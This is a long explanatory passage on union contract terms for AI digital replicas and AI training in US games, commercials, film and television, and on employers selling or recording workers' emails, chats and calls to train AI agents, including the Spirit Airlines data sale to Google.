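Game companies record thousands of lines for a single game and often want more after release, so a voice replica is especially useful to them. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) quotes a message in which SAG-AFTRA told members that the technology was "as seamless and tempting as in any modern medium, if not more so", and complained of determined resistance from employers.

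The two sides disagreed about old recordings. According to a comparison SAG-AFTRA (2025) published in March, the companies wanted the AI rules to cover only performances recorded after the deal took effect, while the union wanted them to cover any new replica, whatever the age of the recordings. This mattered because the companies already held years of dialogue. Slator's account of the final definition of a voice replica refers to recordings made under the union's games contract and mentions no cut-off date.

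SAG-AFTRA members approved the Interactive Media Agreement on 9 July 2025 by 95.04% to 4.96%, according to The Beat's *Video game industry actors pass SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* (2025). It runs until 31 October 2028. Like the film rules, its consent rules require a separately signed document and a reasonably specific description. The company must also tell the performer what kind of game it is, how large the role is, and whether the replica will swear, use slurs or appear in sexual or violent scenes. The company normally can't ask for consent to future games when it first hires a performer, except for a planned series.

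The agreement also requires the company to report, within 90 days of a game's release, which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. Without this report, a performer might have to play through the entire game to count the generated lines. The 2023 screen agreement does not require such a report.

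For a voice replica that generates scripted dialogue, the company owes the performer one session fee for every 300 lines. A line is about ten words, or a single sound such as a monster's grunt. A standard session lasts four hours, so this equals recording 75 lines an hour. SAG-AFTRA's *Tiered Budget Independent Interactive Media Agreement 2025 Rate Sheet* (2025) lists $1,102 for a four-hour session of crowd voices, the same as the full rate for a voice role at the time. The 3% raises of November 2025 and November 2026 bring that to about $1,169. At that rate, a performer whose replica speaks 900 new lines earns three session fees, or about $3,507.

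The price is different if a replica generates its lines during play, such as a shopkeeper character who can chat about anything. The minimum for this "real-time generation" is 7.5 times scale, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. At current rates that is about $8,768, the same as the fee for 2,250 scripted lines. If the company pays it only once, players of a popular game could generate that many lines within minutes, and the company would pay nothing for any lines after that. A performer with any bargaining power should ask for more, or for a share that grows with use.

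The games agreement sets a minimum price for real-time generation, even when the replica is independently created. For other uses of these replicas, the parties can agree on any price, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. On this point, the games agreement is weaker than the 2026 screen agreement.

Performers can suspend their consent during a strike, which stops a company from using their replicas to generate new material. They can't suspend it for the most automated use of their voices, a real-time replica that a company has already built into a game. The companies would presumably have objected that doing so would break a product people had already bought.

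### Advertising

SAG-AFTRA's (2025) contract for commercials, published in May 2025, runs until the end of March 2028. It defines a digital replica as a computer program that can generate new performances, so ordinary retouching of existing footage does not count. The definition applies regardless of when the original recordings were made.

Advertisers must make commercially reasonable efforts to give performers 48 hours' notice. If an advertiser asks for consent only on the day of the shoot and the performer refuses in good faith, the advertiser can end the job but must still pay the performer for that day.

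An advertiser can get consent in advance for later commercials if they are for the same product line and the advertiser starts making them while the first one can still run, normally up to two years. The contract gives an example of how specifically the advertiser must describe the replica's use. In it, a performer agrees that a replica may make their character float, to represent the lightness of a yogurt. That consent also covers a scene in which the performer flies or rides a magic carpet, but not a voiceover, which needs a new description and fresh consent.

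An advertiser owes 1.5 session fees for each commercial in which a replica replaces a live performance, but it can count one session fee towards the cost of running the commercial. Suppose the yogurt commercial runs on streaming services for 13 weeks. The on-camera session fee is $855.20, according to the payment guide that SAG-AFTRA (2026) updated in April, and the streaming fee is $3,000.

| Item | Amount |
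|---|---|
| Session fees: 1.5 × $855.20 | $1,282.80 |
| 13 weeks on streaming services | $3,000.00 |
| Less one session fee | −$855.20 |
| Total | $3,427.60 |

This leaves out any further holding fees, which advertisers pay to keep the option of running a commercial. If an advertiser could credit a live session fee in the same way, the replica would cost $427.60 more than filming the performer. That premium is modest, and filming would lose its price advantage if it required one long flight or an extra day in a studio.

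The commercials contract is stricter than the screen agreement about what happens to the replica afterwards. An advertiser can normally keep the replica only while the commercial may run, or for 24 months if it never made a commercial. Then it must either get written consent to keep the replica longer, or delete every copy and confirm the deletion in writing within 90 days. Finished commercials are exempt from deletion. A strike suspends all consent to new performances.

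Advertisers may not use synthetic performers mainly to save money. An advertiser that does must pay the union's health and retirement plans what a human would have earned. If the use is permitted and a human also appears on camera, the advertiser still pays 1.5 session fees and any running fees, which go to the plans and not to the displaced actor. If no humans appear in the commercial, the advertiser and the union negotiate the contribution, "if any". An advertiser could therefore pay less for replacing the whole cast than for replacing one member of it, unless the union can show that the advertiser did so to save money.

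### When the performer has died

The basic rule in all three fields is that consent a performer gave while alive continues after death unless the performer explicitly limited it. A company that needs new consent must get it from whoever represents the dead performer, usually the estate. It can ask the union only if nobody can identify or find that representative.

In the yogurt example, the performer later dies and the advertiser wants two more commercials. It can make the one with the magic carpet without further consent, because that fits the description the performer agreed to. The other, in which the performer meditates on top of a mountain, falls outside that description, so the advertiser needs the representative's consent and owes the estate the same fees it would have owed the performer.

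Members asked why the union should have any say, and why consent should not end at death. SAG-AFTRA replied that the law gives dead people little protection in creative works such as films, even in states where the right of publicity continues after death, so the contract protects them where the law might not. This is a good answer to the first question. It is less helpful to an actor who doesn't want a replica used after death, because consent continues after death unless the actor writes a limit into it when signing.

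The union says that before it acts, it will make sure a producer has tried all reasonable ways of finding the representative. It advises estates to add their details to state registries such as California's, where a producer is likely to look. It also planned a system for members to leave instructions about what it should do if a producer asks. Under the screen agreement, the representative is whoever holds the dead performer's exclusive rights "as determined by applicable law". Where state law recognises no such rights after death, a producer might say there is nobody to ask, and the union could then be the only one able to refuse.

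The union can consent on a dead actor's behalf only when no representative can be found. If the actor's daughter holds the rights and turns down a sequel, the producer can't get consent from the union instead. The union may still object when a family agrees, as it did to an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in a video game that the actor's family had approved.

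## What union agreements say about training itself

A film actor who refuses a digital replica usually can't stop the studio from training an AI model on the finished film. The replica rules in SAG-AFTRA's agreements protect a recognisable voice or likeness. They don't apply if a video generator trained on thousands of films learns something from every performance without reproducing anyone.

### Why actors got no ban in 2023

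Many actors wanted the 2023 screen agreement to ban training on their work. SAG-AFTRA said in its FAQs on the deal that "an outright ban was not something that we could achieve in this round". It expected the rules on training to come from several places, including the courts and the US Copyright Office. It said it could return to the subject if they decided that training requires consent.

The other Hollywood unions had not won a ban either. According to SAG-AFTRA, the directors' agreement did not mention AI training, and the writers had only reserved the right to argue that their contract or the law prohibits it. SAG-AFTRA said it had kept the same right, although its own contract does not mention it. Reserving this right makes it harder for a studio to claim that the union accepted training by signing, but it doesn't stop the studio from training.

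When a contract has no terms on training, the studio benefits because it owns the film. The union had negotiated an exception that requires actors' consent for replicas, but not one for training. Unions have since negotiated some terms on training, which differ widely.

| Who is covered | Rule on training | Whose consent | Pay for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors in US commercials, 2025 | Ban on training generative AI without consent | The union's | No set price |
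| Actors in US film and television, 2026 | Notice of certain paid licences, and a meeting on request | Nobody's | Open to discussion |
| Writers in US film and television, 2026 | Similar notice and discussion, plus the 2023 reservation of rights | Nobody's | Open to discussion |
| Journalists at Le Monde | A share of income from AI licences | Nobody's | 25% of that income |

### Union consent for commercials

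SAG-AFTRA (2025) described the rule in its commercials contracts as the first to restrict AI training on performers' work. Von Till, Fritch and Crabtree-Ireland (2025), in *Members vote 96.90% to 3.10% to approve the Commercials Contracts*, told members that nobody could train generative AI on their covered performances "without consent", but did not specify whose. The contract between SAG-AFTRA and the advertisers requires "consent of the Union" and does not mention the performer's consent.

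Individual performers therefore can't block training that the union agrees to, or agree to it without the union. The contract also sets no price and does not require the union to pass any payment on to the performers whose work is used. US labour law gives them some protection, since a union may not represent its members arbitrarily, in bad faith or in a discriminatory way. But a performer whose only complaint is that the union accepted too little money would probably lose.

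The ban covers the "results and proceeds" of a performer's work, which should include outtakes as well as finished commercials. It also applies to old recordings, so an advertiser needs the union's consent to train on, for example, a commercial it made in 1998 under an earlier union contract. Audio commercials come under the same AI terms, according to SAG-AFTRA's summary (2025). The contract's term ends in March 2028, but the contract and its ban stay in force until one side ends the contract with 60 days' notice.

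The ban covers only generative AI, which the contract describes as systems that learn patterns from data and produce content. An advertiser could probably still train software that only predicts which commercials will hold viewers' attention. Fine-tuning a model to replicate a performer's voice also trains generative AI on their performance, but the contract has separate rules for replicas, which require the performer's consent. The sensible reading is that an agency doesn't need the union's approval for every replica, but would need it to use the same recordings to improve a general voice model.

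An advertiser can also sell a commercial, and is then no longer responsible for whether the buyer follows the AI rules. The buyer must sign an agreement to follow the union contract, so the ban should still apply. But if a small company buys a library of old commercials, trains a model on them and then goes bankrupt, the union can't recover the loss from the original advertiser. For digital replicas, the 2026 screen agreement normally keeps the seller responsible.

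A partner at the law firm DLA Piper led the talks for the advertisers. The firm's *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025) summarises the terms on replicas and synthetic performers but does not mention the ban on training, so an advertiser that relied on it could miss the ban.

### The notice clause in the 2026 screen agreement

Film and television actors got much less. The Association of Talent Agents summarises a clause that requires a producer to notify SAG-AFTRA in writing when it licenses performances for AI training. If the union asks, the producer must meet to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The clause applies only if the licence meets all of these conditions:

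- The licence goes to a "non-affiliated third party", meaning a company outside the producer's own corporate group.
- It "provides for compensation to the Producer".
- It covers performances in the picture or soundtrack of a production made under the union's screen agreements.
- Its purpose is to train a generative AI system that is both "public-facing" and "commercially-available".

Suppose a studio owns a film made under the agreement and wants to use it for training.

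| What the studio does | Must it notify the union? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its own model for visual effects | No | It grants no licence, and the public can't use the model |
| Licenses the film to a sister company that sells a video generator | No | The sister company is affiliated |
| Gives an outside developer a free licence | No | The licence brings the studio no compensation |
| Sells an outside developer a licence to train a public video generator | Yes | It meets every condition |

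A studio can keep a model internal even when an outside company builds it. In September 2024 the studio Lionsgate agreed to let Runway, an AI video company, train a model on its film and television library for Lionsgate's own use. A similar deal today would probably not require notice, because the public could not use the model. If the developer later offered the model to the public, the union could argue that notice was due then, but the studio could reply that it had not licensed the library for that purpose.

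The exception for affiliates matters because some studios belong to companies that build AI. WGA's *2026 MBA MOA* (2026) lists Amazon Studios and Apple Development among the companies bound by the writers' agreement, and both parent groups develop AI models. Amazon's studio could grant a licence to another part of Amazon without notifying the actors' union. An independent studio would have to notify the union before or after selling the same kind of licence, even though actors would have the same interest in both deals.

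Compensation is hard to define. It should include shares in the AI company or free computing time if the licence provides for them. A studio might instead grant a free licence and negotiate a discount on the developer's software in a separate contract. An arbitrator could treat the two contracts as one deal, but only if the union found out about them.

The last condition also leaves gaps. A developer that sells a model only to film companies could say that the model is not public-facing. One that gives a model away could say that the model is not commercially available, even if millions of people download it. The clause covers only training, so it might not apply to a licence to use clips as references while a finished model generates video. The replica rules could still apply if the video showed a recognisable actor.

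Actors can't veto even the paid licence in the last row. The producer must give notice when it "grants" a licence, so the notice could come after the deal is signed. The union may have to keep the details confidential, in which case an actor might never learn that a developer paid for their film. If a studio failed to give notice, the union could take it to arbitration, but would struggle to prove a financial loss because the studio owed the actors no set payment.

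The clause also does not cover training without a licence, because a developer that copies a film from the internet has no contract with the union and the studio has nothing to report.

### What the writers reserved, and what they got

In 2023, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, asked for a rule that material covered by its agreement "can't be used to train AI", according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The studios initially offered annual meetings about technology. After a strike of nearly five months, the two sides agreed to meet at least twice a year if the guild asked, and to leave open whether the material could be used for training.

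The agreement describes the law on generative AI as uncertain and records that "each party is reserving all rights". Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* explains that the guild can still argue, on behalf of any writer, that using the writer's material to develop generative AI falls within the writer's reserved rights and that the law does not otherwise permit it. The studios also reserved their rights and can argue the opposite. *Business Musings* (2023), a blog about the writing business, reports an initial view that the guild had missed its chance with this clause.

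The guild tried to use the reservation in December 2024, when it wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, urging them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The letter relied on "separated rights", which the writers' agreement gives to many writers of original scripts. The guild argued that these writers keep the right to license their work for AI training, and that studios hold this right in trust and must defend it. If that is correct, a studio might also need a writer's permission to train on an original script. The argument is much weaker for a writer hired to adapt a comic book the studio already owns, because that writer normally has no separated rights.

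The Writers Guild of America began its 2026 talks wanting payment for AI training on writers' work, according to ShofHub's *Writers Guild of America Demands Compensation for Use of Their Texts* (2026), which credits a Variety report. The resulting deal does not guarantee payment. Companies must notify the guild in writing if they license scripts, or productions based on them, to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers, according to its summary of the deal (WGA, 2026).

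Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) describes the writers' clause as covering licences to "third parties" for public-facing, commercially available systems. This clause is close to the actors' version, though a writer might argue that a sister company counts as a third party. The directors' 2026 agreement also requires companies to be open about licensing covered work to train commercial systems.

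Writers also create material that never becomes a script. The guild tells members to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, because a transcript gives the company written material it hasn't paid for. A transcript might also fall outside the new notice rule, which covers scripts and the productions based on them. A writer who agrees to a transcript should at least get a written promise that nobody will train on it.

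### Why winning in court might not be enough

In October 2026 the WGA joined SAG-AFTRA and the directors' and musicians' unions in supporting The New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. The unions told the court that AI companies had trained models on their members' scripts, programmes and music without consent. The previous year, the WGA and SAG-AFTRA had backed the news and information company Thomson Reuters in a similar case.

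If the newspaper wins, AI companies may have to buy more licences. In film and television, the studio usually owns the copyright and sells the licence, so a win could bring studios valuable new income without entitling actors or writers to any of it. If courts decide that training is generally fair use, developers will have less reason to pay anyone. The unions therefore need both a favourable copyright ruling and a contract that shares the money.

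### Journalists who get a share

The French newspaper Le Monde signed a licence with OpenAI in March 2024 and pays its journalists 25% of what it earns from AI licences. If a licence brought in €2 million and 500 journalists divided their share equally, each would receive €1,000.

The journalists' union had an existing principle to build on. A 2019 French law gives press publishers a right to charge online services for reusing their articles, and entitles journalists to an "appropriate and equitable" share of the income. Publishers and unions negotiate the percentage, and a public commission can set it if they fail to agree. American newspapers normally own their staff's articles outright, so their staff journalists need a union or individual contract to get a share.

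The French arrangement pays journalists, but a journalist who objects to AI cannot stop the newspaper from licensing their articles. What journalists receive also depends on how the publisher describes the income. If an AI company pays partly for articles and partly for help with developing software, the publisher has a reason to attribute more of the money to the software.

### What refusing a scan can achieve in Britain

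The British union Equity has campaigned over both scanning and training. Its members have threatened almost unanimously to refuse to be scanned. Refusing could make it harder for a producer to build replicas, but it would not stop the producer from training a model on footage it already has.

British law by default gives actors more control over footage of their performances than American law does. Anyone who wants to copy a recording of a performance normally needs the performer's consent. Actors usually sign this right over to the producer, so a dispute about training may depend on how much an old contract transferred. A producer would point to words such as "all uses", while the actor could argue that nobody had training in mind when they signed.

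Equity has also threatened to use data protection law. In October 2025 it said it would organise large numbers of members to ask AI and entertainment companies what personal data they held about them. The announcement followed a complaint by a Scottish actor that her image had contributed to Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". Companies normally have a month to answer. Their answers could reveal training that a producer would never have reported, although a developer that can't connect its data to names may have little to disclose.

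The deal that Equity recommended to its members in November 2026 protects digital likenesses. Actors reading it need to know whether it also has a separate rule on training.

### Who should decide, and who gets paid

Studios have practical reasons to want to keep the decision. An AI developer may want thousands of films at once, each with dozens or hundreds of performers, and one refusal could delay the whole licence. Studios also paid for the films and took the risk that nobody would watch them. If they had to add a union payment to every licence, some developers would risk relying on fair use and pay nothing.

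The first of these points is a good argument against asking every performer but a weak one against asking the union, since the commercials contract shows that one organisation can answer for everyone. Asking only the union leaves individual performers without a veto, which some will find as objectionable as leaving the decision to the studio.

The unions base their case for payment on residuals, which actors and writers already receive when a film reaches a new market. *Guild Stays on Top of AI Developments*, an article in the WGA's magazine Written By, says the union has spent years fighting for "a share in the value" of writers' work. Training data looks like another such market for films. The studio may also gain from both the licence fee and cheaper production later, while an actor could lose work to the resulting model.

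Studios can reply that residuals are payments for showing a film, and training doesn't involve showing it to anyone. It is also hard to work out how much one performance contributed to a model, but studios could avoid that problem as Le Monde does, by sharing a fixed percentage of the licence fee. The case for sharing the income therefore seems stronger than the case for giving every performer a veto.

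Bargaining power probably explains the contracts better than these arguments do. Few advertisers sell old commercials as training data, so they lost little by accepting a ban. Studios own large libraries that AI companies may pay for, and a union veto would have reduced the studios' control over those libraries.

The writers also had a more urgent problem with their health fund, which was under strain because jobs had disappeared and medical costs had risen. According to the WGA, a writer had to earn nearly $190,000 a year for the resulting contributions to cover the average cost of care. The union won a projected $321 million in additional contributions to the fund, including $280 million in new money from the companies, and accepted higher costs for members. Another strike would have been hard to sustain with less work available, and a payment for licences that studios might never sell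 was easier to give up than health insurance.

The order of the talks may also have mattered. The writers settled during the six-week break in the actors' talks. Once the studios had agreed with the writers on notice and discussion, they had little reason to offer the actors a veto or a guaranteed payment.

Both screen agreements run until mid-2030. By then, the notices should give the unions a better idea than they had in 2026 of what studios charge for training licences. The unions will know much less about models that studios train for themselves or with sister companies.

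## Training on employees' emails, chats and recorded calls

Most workers have no union agreement that mentions AI training, and nobody would recognise them from their emails. An American employer can usually train a model on their work records (the emails, chats, calls, documents and screen activity they produce at work) and can usually sell those records to an AI company. Few buyers wanted them until recently, but in 2026 Google paid $10 million for the archive of a bankrupt airline.

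### Why AI developers want old emails

Developers want companies' emails, chats and recorded calls for training AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using ordinary software. These records show how people did their work, including who asked for help, which figure turned out to be wrong and what the manager changed, whereas public web pages mostly show the finished product.

One use of work records is to build simulated workplaces for training AI agents. Surge AI, which supplies training data, buys these records to make what it calls "reinforcement-learning gyms", according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting. A gym based on an airline might include a copied inbox, calendar and chat system. The developer asks an agent to find a new crew after a storm, and a program scores the result, perhaps by comparing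 it with what the staff did. Training then makes the successful actions more likely. Nick Heiner, who leads this work at Surge, says a varied and detailed chat history from one company can be worth more than another company's chats, emails and calendars combined.

Much of this data comes from failed startups. Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto company in 2026, got about $25,000 for its code and expected about $15,000 more for its files and messages. His broker, SimpleClosure, helps startups shut down. It began selling data in April and had handled more than 150 deals by October. Some companies get six-figure sums, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026).

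No published test compares agents trained on real work records with agents trained on invented ones, so buyers of real records may be overpaying. This makes little difference to the workers, because the records leave the company whatever buyers pay.

### Why US employers can usually do this

Staff emails are normally works made for hire, so the employer owns the copyright. Contractors may own the copyright in theirs, but sellers of company emails rarely separate them from staff emails.

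Most large employers have a policy saying the company may read anything on its systems, and American courts tend to enforce such policies. In 2011 a California appeals court held that a woman's emails to her lawyer were not confidential, because she had sent them from her work account and the policy warned her that they weren't private. A year earlier, New Jersey's highest court had ruled the other way for a nurse who used a personal webmail account on a work laptop. Workers' messages are therefore more likely to stay private if they are sent from a personal account, and more so if they are also sent from a personal device.

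Those cases were about whether an employer could read or use the messages in a dispute. A policy that allows monitoring does not obviously tell staff that the company may sell their messages to an AI developer. But an American worker who objects needs a law or contract that forbids the sale, and often neither exists. Most US privacy laws exclude workers, according to *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026). California is the main exception, and Illinois's biometric law may cover recorded calls.

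European employers need a legal basis to reuse employees' emails, chats and recorded calls for AI training. Adi Tahiri, chief technology officer of the call-centre company Konecta, thinks the airline Spirit's data deal with Google would not have been lawful in Europe, according to destinationCRM's *Spirit Sells Off Customer Data to Google*.

Some American limits apply regardless of the company's device policy. Client contracts often require confidentiality, and federal disability law restricts what an employer can do with medical information it collects from staff. A company that sells emails to or from its lawyers could also lose the right to keep them out of court.

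### What Spirit Airlines sold

Spirit, a low-cost American airline, entered bankruptcy for the second time in August 2025 and stopped flying in May 2026. In June the bankruptcy court approved procedures for auctioning its assets, and on 14 August Spirit chose Google as the winning bidder for its data, according to PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for $10 million* (2026).

The archive held about 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat system. It also included about 30 million lines of code and more than 175,000 employee records, according to George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026). The sale left out Spirit's 97.5 million passenger profiles. Some of the employee data dated back to 1986. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji write that the employee data included time cards, payroll records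 and tax forms.

If the messages were the only thing of value in the sale, Google paid about 1.7 cents for each one ($10 million ÷ 600 million). At that price, a flight attendant who had sent 10,000 messages would have contributed about $167 of the total. The true price per message is probably lower, since the code was also worth something. In Miskell's sale, the files and messages made up three-eighths of the expected total. The same share here would put the price at about 0.6 cents a message, but this is only a rough guide because companies differ so much.

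At these prices, each worker's share would be small. Members of the flight attendants' union were worried about what the messages revealed, and the union did not ask for a share.

### The flight attendants' objection

The Association of Flight Attendants (AFA) objected in court four days after the auction result, pointing out that the sale agreement protected customers far better than staff, although the staff records were more confidential. According to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*, the agreement protected almost all kinds of consumer data but not most "team member" information, such as time cards, travel records and tax forms.

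Google replied that it would receive no personal information, because an outside firm would remove it first. *'Adding insult to injury'* (Hong, 2026) quotes the clause meant to guarantee this, which excluded information about "a consumer" and anything else that counts as personal data "under applicable data protection laws". The second exclusion protects employees only if the applicable laws cover them, and most American ones don't.

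Bankruptcy law has a similar gap. When a company sells customers' personal information, the court may have to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to examine the sale. This rule covers people who gave their details to get a product or service for personal use, not those who gave them to get a job. The ombudsman in Spirit's case reported that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. Lawyers at Patterson Belknap think the sale exposed gaps in the bankruptcy rules, particularly for employees (Law360's *Data Sale In Spirit Bankruptcy Raises Novel Privacy Risks*).

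Sara Nelson, the president of the AFA, said "We did not and do not consent" in a statement published by its parent union, CWA. The AFA's legal objection was narrower. It wanted flight attendants' information taken out, but told the court it did not want to undo the auction or stop Spirit from making money from data.

### Outside pressure on the deal

On 1 October the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the law professor Seema Patel filed a brief supporting the union. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, lawyers at EPIC, explain that staff messages can show who was organising for better pay, who was ill and what was happening in someone's family. They also argue that neither the union nor the employees could have enforced Google's promises under the original agreement, because they weren't parties to it.

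EPIC also argues, in a brief quoted in its *Companies are selling worker data to train AI*, that if creditors can sell worker data as an asset, employers will have a reason to collect more of it and never delete it. This seems right, although 1.7 cents a message would not by itself justify much extra collection. The greater danger may be that companies stop deleting what they already have.

A week later, 121 members of Congress, led by Representative Steven Horsford and Senator Elizabeth Warren, wrote to the heads of Google and Spirit (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*). Their letter asked for conditions on the transfer (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). One concern was that even after a firm had removed the names, someone could identify a small group of workers by combining messages with crew bases and employment histories.

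### The case for selling

A bankrupt company has to raise what it can for its creditors, who can include its workers. Selling an archive can raise some of that money. Nelson told Hong that Spirit's flight attendants were still waiting for accrued vacation and sick pay. US bankruptcy law gives some recent wage claims priority over ordinary debts, though secured lenders usually come first. A data sale can therefore, in principle, help pay the workers whose messages are sold.

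Google said it wanted to know how a business runs and had "no interest" in information about individuals. Spirit said price wasn't its only consideration. According to CX Today's *Google's Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question*, the rival bidder Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, offered $7 million if it could remove the personal details with its own tools, but only $5 million if it had to use an outside firm. It later offered $10 million if it could use its own process. Spirit accepted $10 million from Google, with an outside firm removing the personal details, and kept Mercor as a backup at $7.5 million.

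The outside firm was less independent than this suggests. The August agreement let Google choose the firm and required Google to pay it, on top of the $10 million, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. A buyer can reasonably cover this cost, but a firm that wants more work from Google has some reason to leave in details that make the data useful.

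### What the unions won

The AFA withdrew its objection on 9 November after Google accepted new terms, and other unions withdrew theirs too, according to Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google*. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) describes what the unions obtained.

| Request | November terms |
|---|---|
| The union: remove all flight attendant data | Google gets no health or medical data, alcohol and drug test results, safety and disciplinary records, or identity documents |
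| Lawmakers: also remove time cards, payroll and training records | Not among the exclusions the union cited |
| Lawmakers: agree the de-identification method with workers | A "rigorous" process, and a mandatory review by an independent assessor chosen with the union |
| Lawmakers: limit later use | Google will not try to re-identify anyone |

The exclusions are probably the most valuable of these terms, because nobody can leak or reconstruct a drug test result that Google never received. The assessor partly offsets Google's control over the firm doing the work.

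Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November, finding that the procedures for preparing the data complied with the applicable data protection laws. Few of those laws cover employees, so the finding is limited. It does not settle whether workers must agree to such a sale or have any say in it. Workers affected by later sales may have no union to object for them.

### How well de-identification works on messages

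De-identification means removing or altering details so that data no longer identifies a particular person. Software can find most names and phone numbers. It is less reliable when someone writes to ask whether "she" will be back from surgery before the Cancún trip. That message names nobody, but anyone who worked at that base may know who "she" is.

A few ordinary facts can identify someone. Suppose 400 of an airline's 4,000 flight attendants are based in Las Vegas, and eight of those speak Portuguese. If a message shows that its author is one of those eight and missed training in March because of jury service, it probably fits only one person.

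Researchers have measured how few details are needed to identify people in data without names. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and postcode were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye calculated in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019) that 15 demographic details would correctly identify 99.98% of them. Narayanan and Shmatikov studied film ratings that Netflix had released without names in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008). Eight of a subscriber's ratings, with rough dates, were enough to pick out 99% of subscribers' records, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

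Those studies used tables of facts. Emails are closer to the material in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), in which Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used language models to match anonymous online accounts to people by what they had written. At best, the models identified 68% of the people, with nine out of ten matches correct. The best older method identified almost nobody. De-identification that was adequate a few years ago may no longer be.

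None of these figures measures the risk to Spirit's staff. Many work messages are as short as "gate 12, ok", and anyone trying to identify who wrote them would first need access to the archive. Google has promised not to try to identify the writers. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that the danger comes each time someone copies, licenses or steals such a dataset. Bhatnagar sells privacy services, but the point is sound, because Google's promise does not bind anyone who steals the data.

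Hong also reports the union's more technical concern that the agreement might preserve "referential integrity", meaning that the firm replaces each name with the same code throughout. If Maria Lopez becomes Employee 4471 in every message, an agent can learn how one person handled a problem over several weeks. But anyone who works out that she wrote one message can then identify all her others. Using a new code for each conversation would be safer, but it would remove much of what the buyer wants. Experts interviewed for Law360's *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns* doubted how useful the data would be if the parties removed too much.

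A trained model can also repeat passages from its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) extracted more than 600 such passages from an early OpenAI model, some containing people's names and contact details. Developers have since got better at preventing this, but the risk is another reason to remove sensitive messages before training.

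Even perfect de-identification would not stop an AI agent from learning a scheduler's job from workers' messages and then doing that job elsewhere. Workers who object to this need a say over training or a share of the money, which privacy rules don't provide.

### Meta's recording of its own staff

Employers can train AI on new recordings of their staff's work as well as on old archives. In April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta was installing software on US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in certain work applications and websites, and to take occasional screenshots. Meta wanted to teach AI agents to use computers as people do, such as by choosing from menus and using keyboard shortcuts. It said that it would not use the recordings to assess performance and that it had safeguards for sensitive content. Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, told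 staff that they could not opt out on company laptops.

Meta at least told its employees what it was collecting and why. Spirit could hardly have done that, because its data was collected years before anyone wanted it. But notice is of limited use to people who can't refuse. Employees who know about the software can avoid messaging their doctor on a work laptop, but they can't do their jobs without using a mouse.

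American law requires little more than notice. New York, for example, requires employers to tell new staff in writing about electronic monitoring, but gives staff no right to refuse it. In Germany, a works council would have to agree to monitoring software before the employer used it.

Keeping the model internal removes the risk of a sale to a stranger, but it can expose what employees wrote to colleagues and managers, who know them in a way that a buyer such as Google does not. If an internal assistant repeats a complaint about a supervisor, the supervisor may recognise who wrote it even without a name.

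### Learning from the best agents' calls

Callers have long heard that a company may record them "for training", and most probably assumed this meant training staff. Tahiri told destinationCRM that Google's purchase of customer-service data gives the phrase a new meaning.

A company that wants an AI voice agent can transcribe its recorded calls, mark the ones in which employees solved the customer's problem, and fine-tune a model on those transcripts. If the agent speaks in a stock voice, the employees whose calls trained it have no claim based on their likeness.

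The best evidence on what workers' knowledge is worth comes from written support chats. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant trained on past conversations, with particular attention to those of the top performers. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. New and less skilled agents gained most, and the best ones gained little. In effect, the company had passed on its top performers' methods to everyone else. The top performers had a fair case for a bonus, but no American law requires one.

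A call-centre agent who refuses to be recorded will usually have to find another job. Customers may have more power. California requires everyone on a confidential call to agree to its recording, and it also restricts outsiders from listening in. In February 2025 a federal judge there let callers sue Google over AI software that it supplied to other companies' call centres. The judge thought it was enough that Google could use the calls to improve its own models, whether or not it did. An employer that sends recordings to a software supplier therefore has reason to check what the contract lets the supplier do with them.

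Staff have sometimes reversed AI-related job cuts without having any right over the training data. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The finance workers' union challenged the cuts and said call volumes were rising. The bank apologised in August and let the staff keep their jobs.

### Washington State's proposed ban

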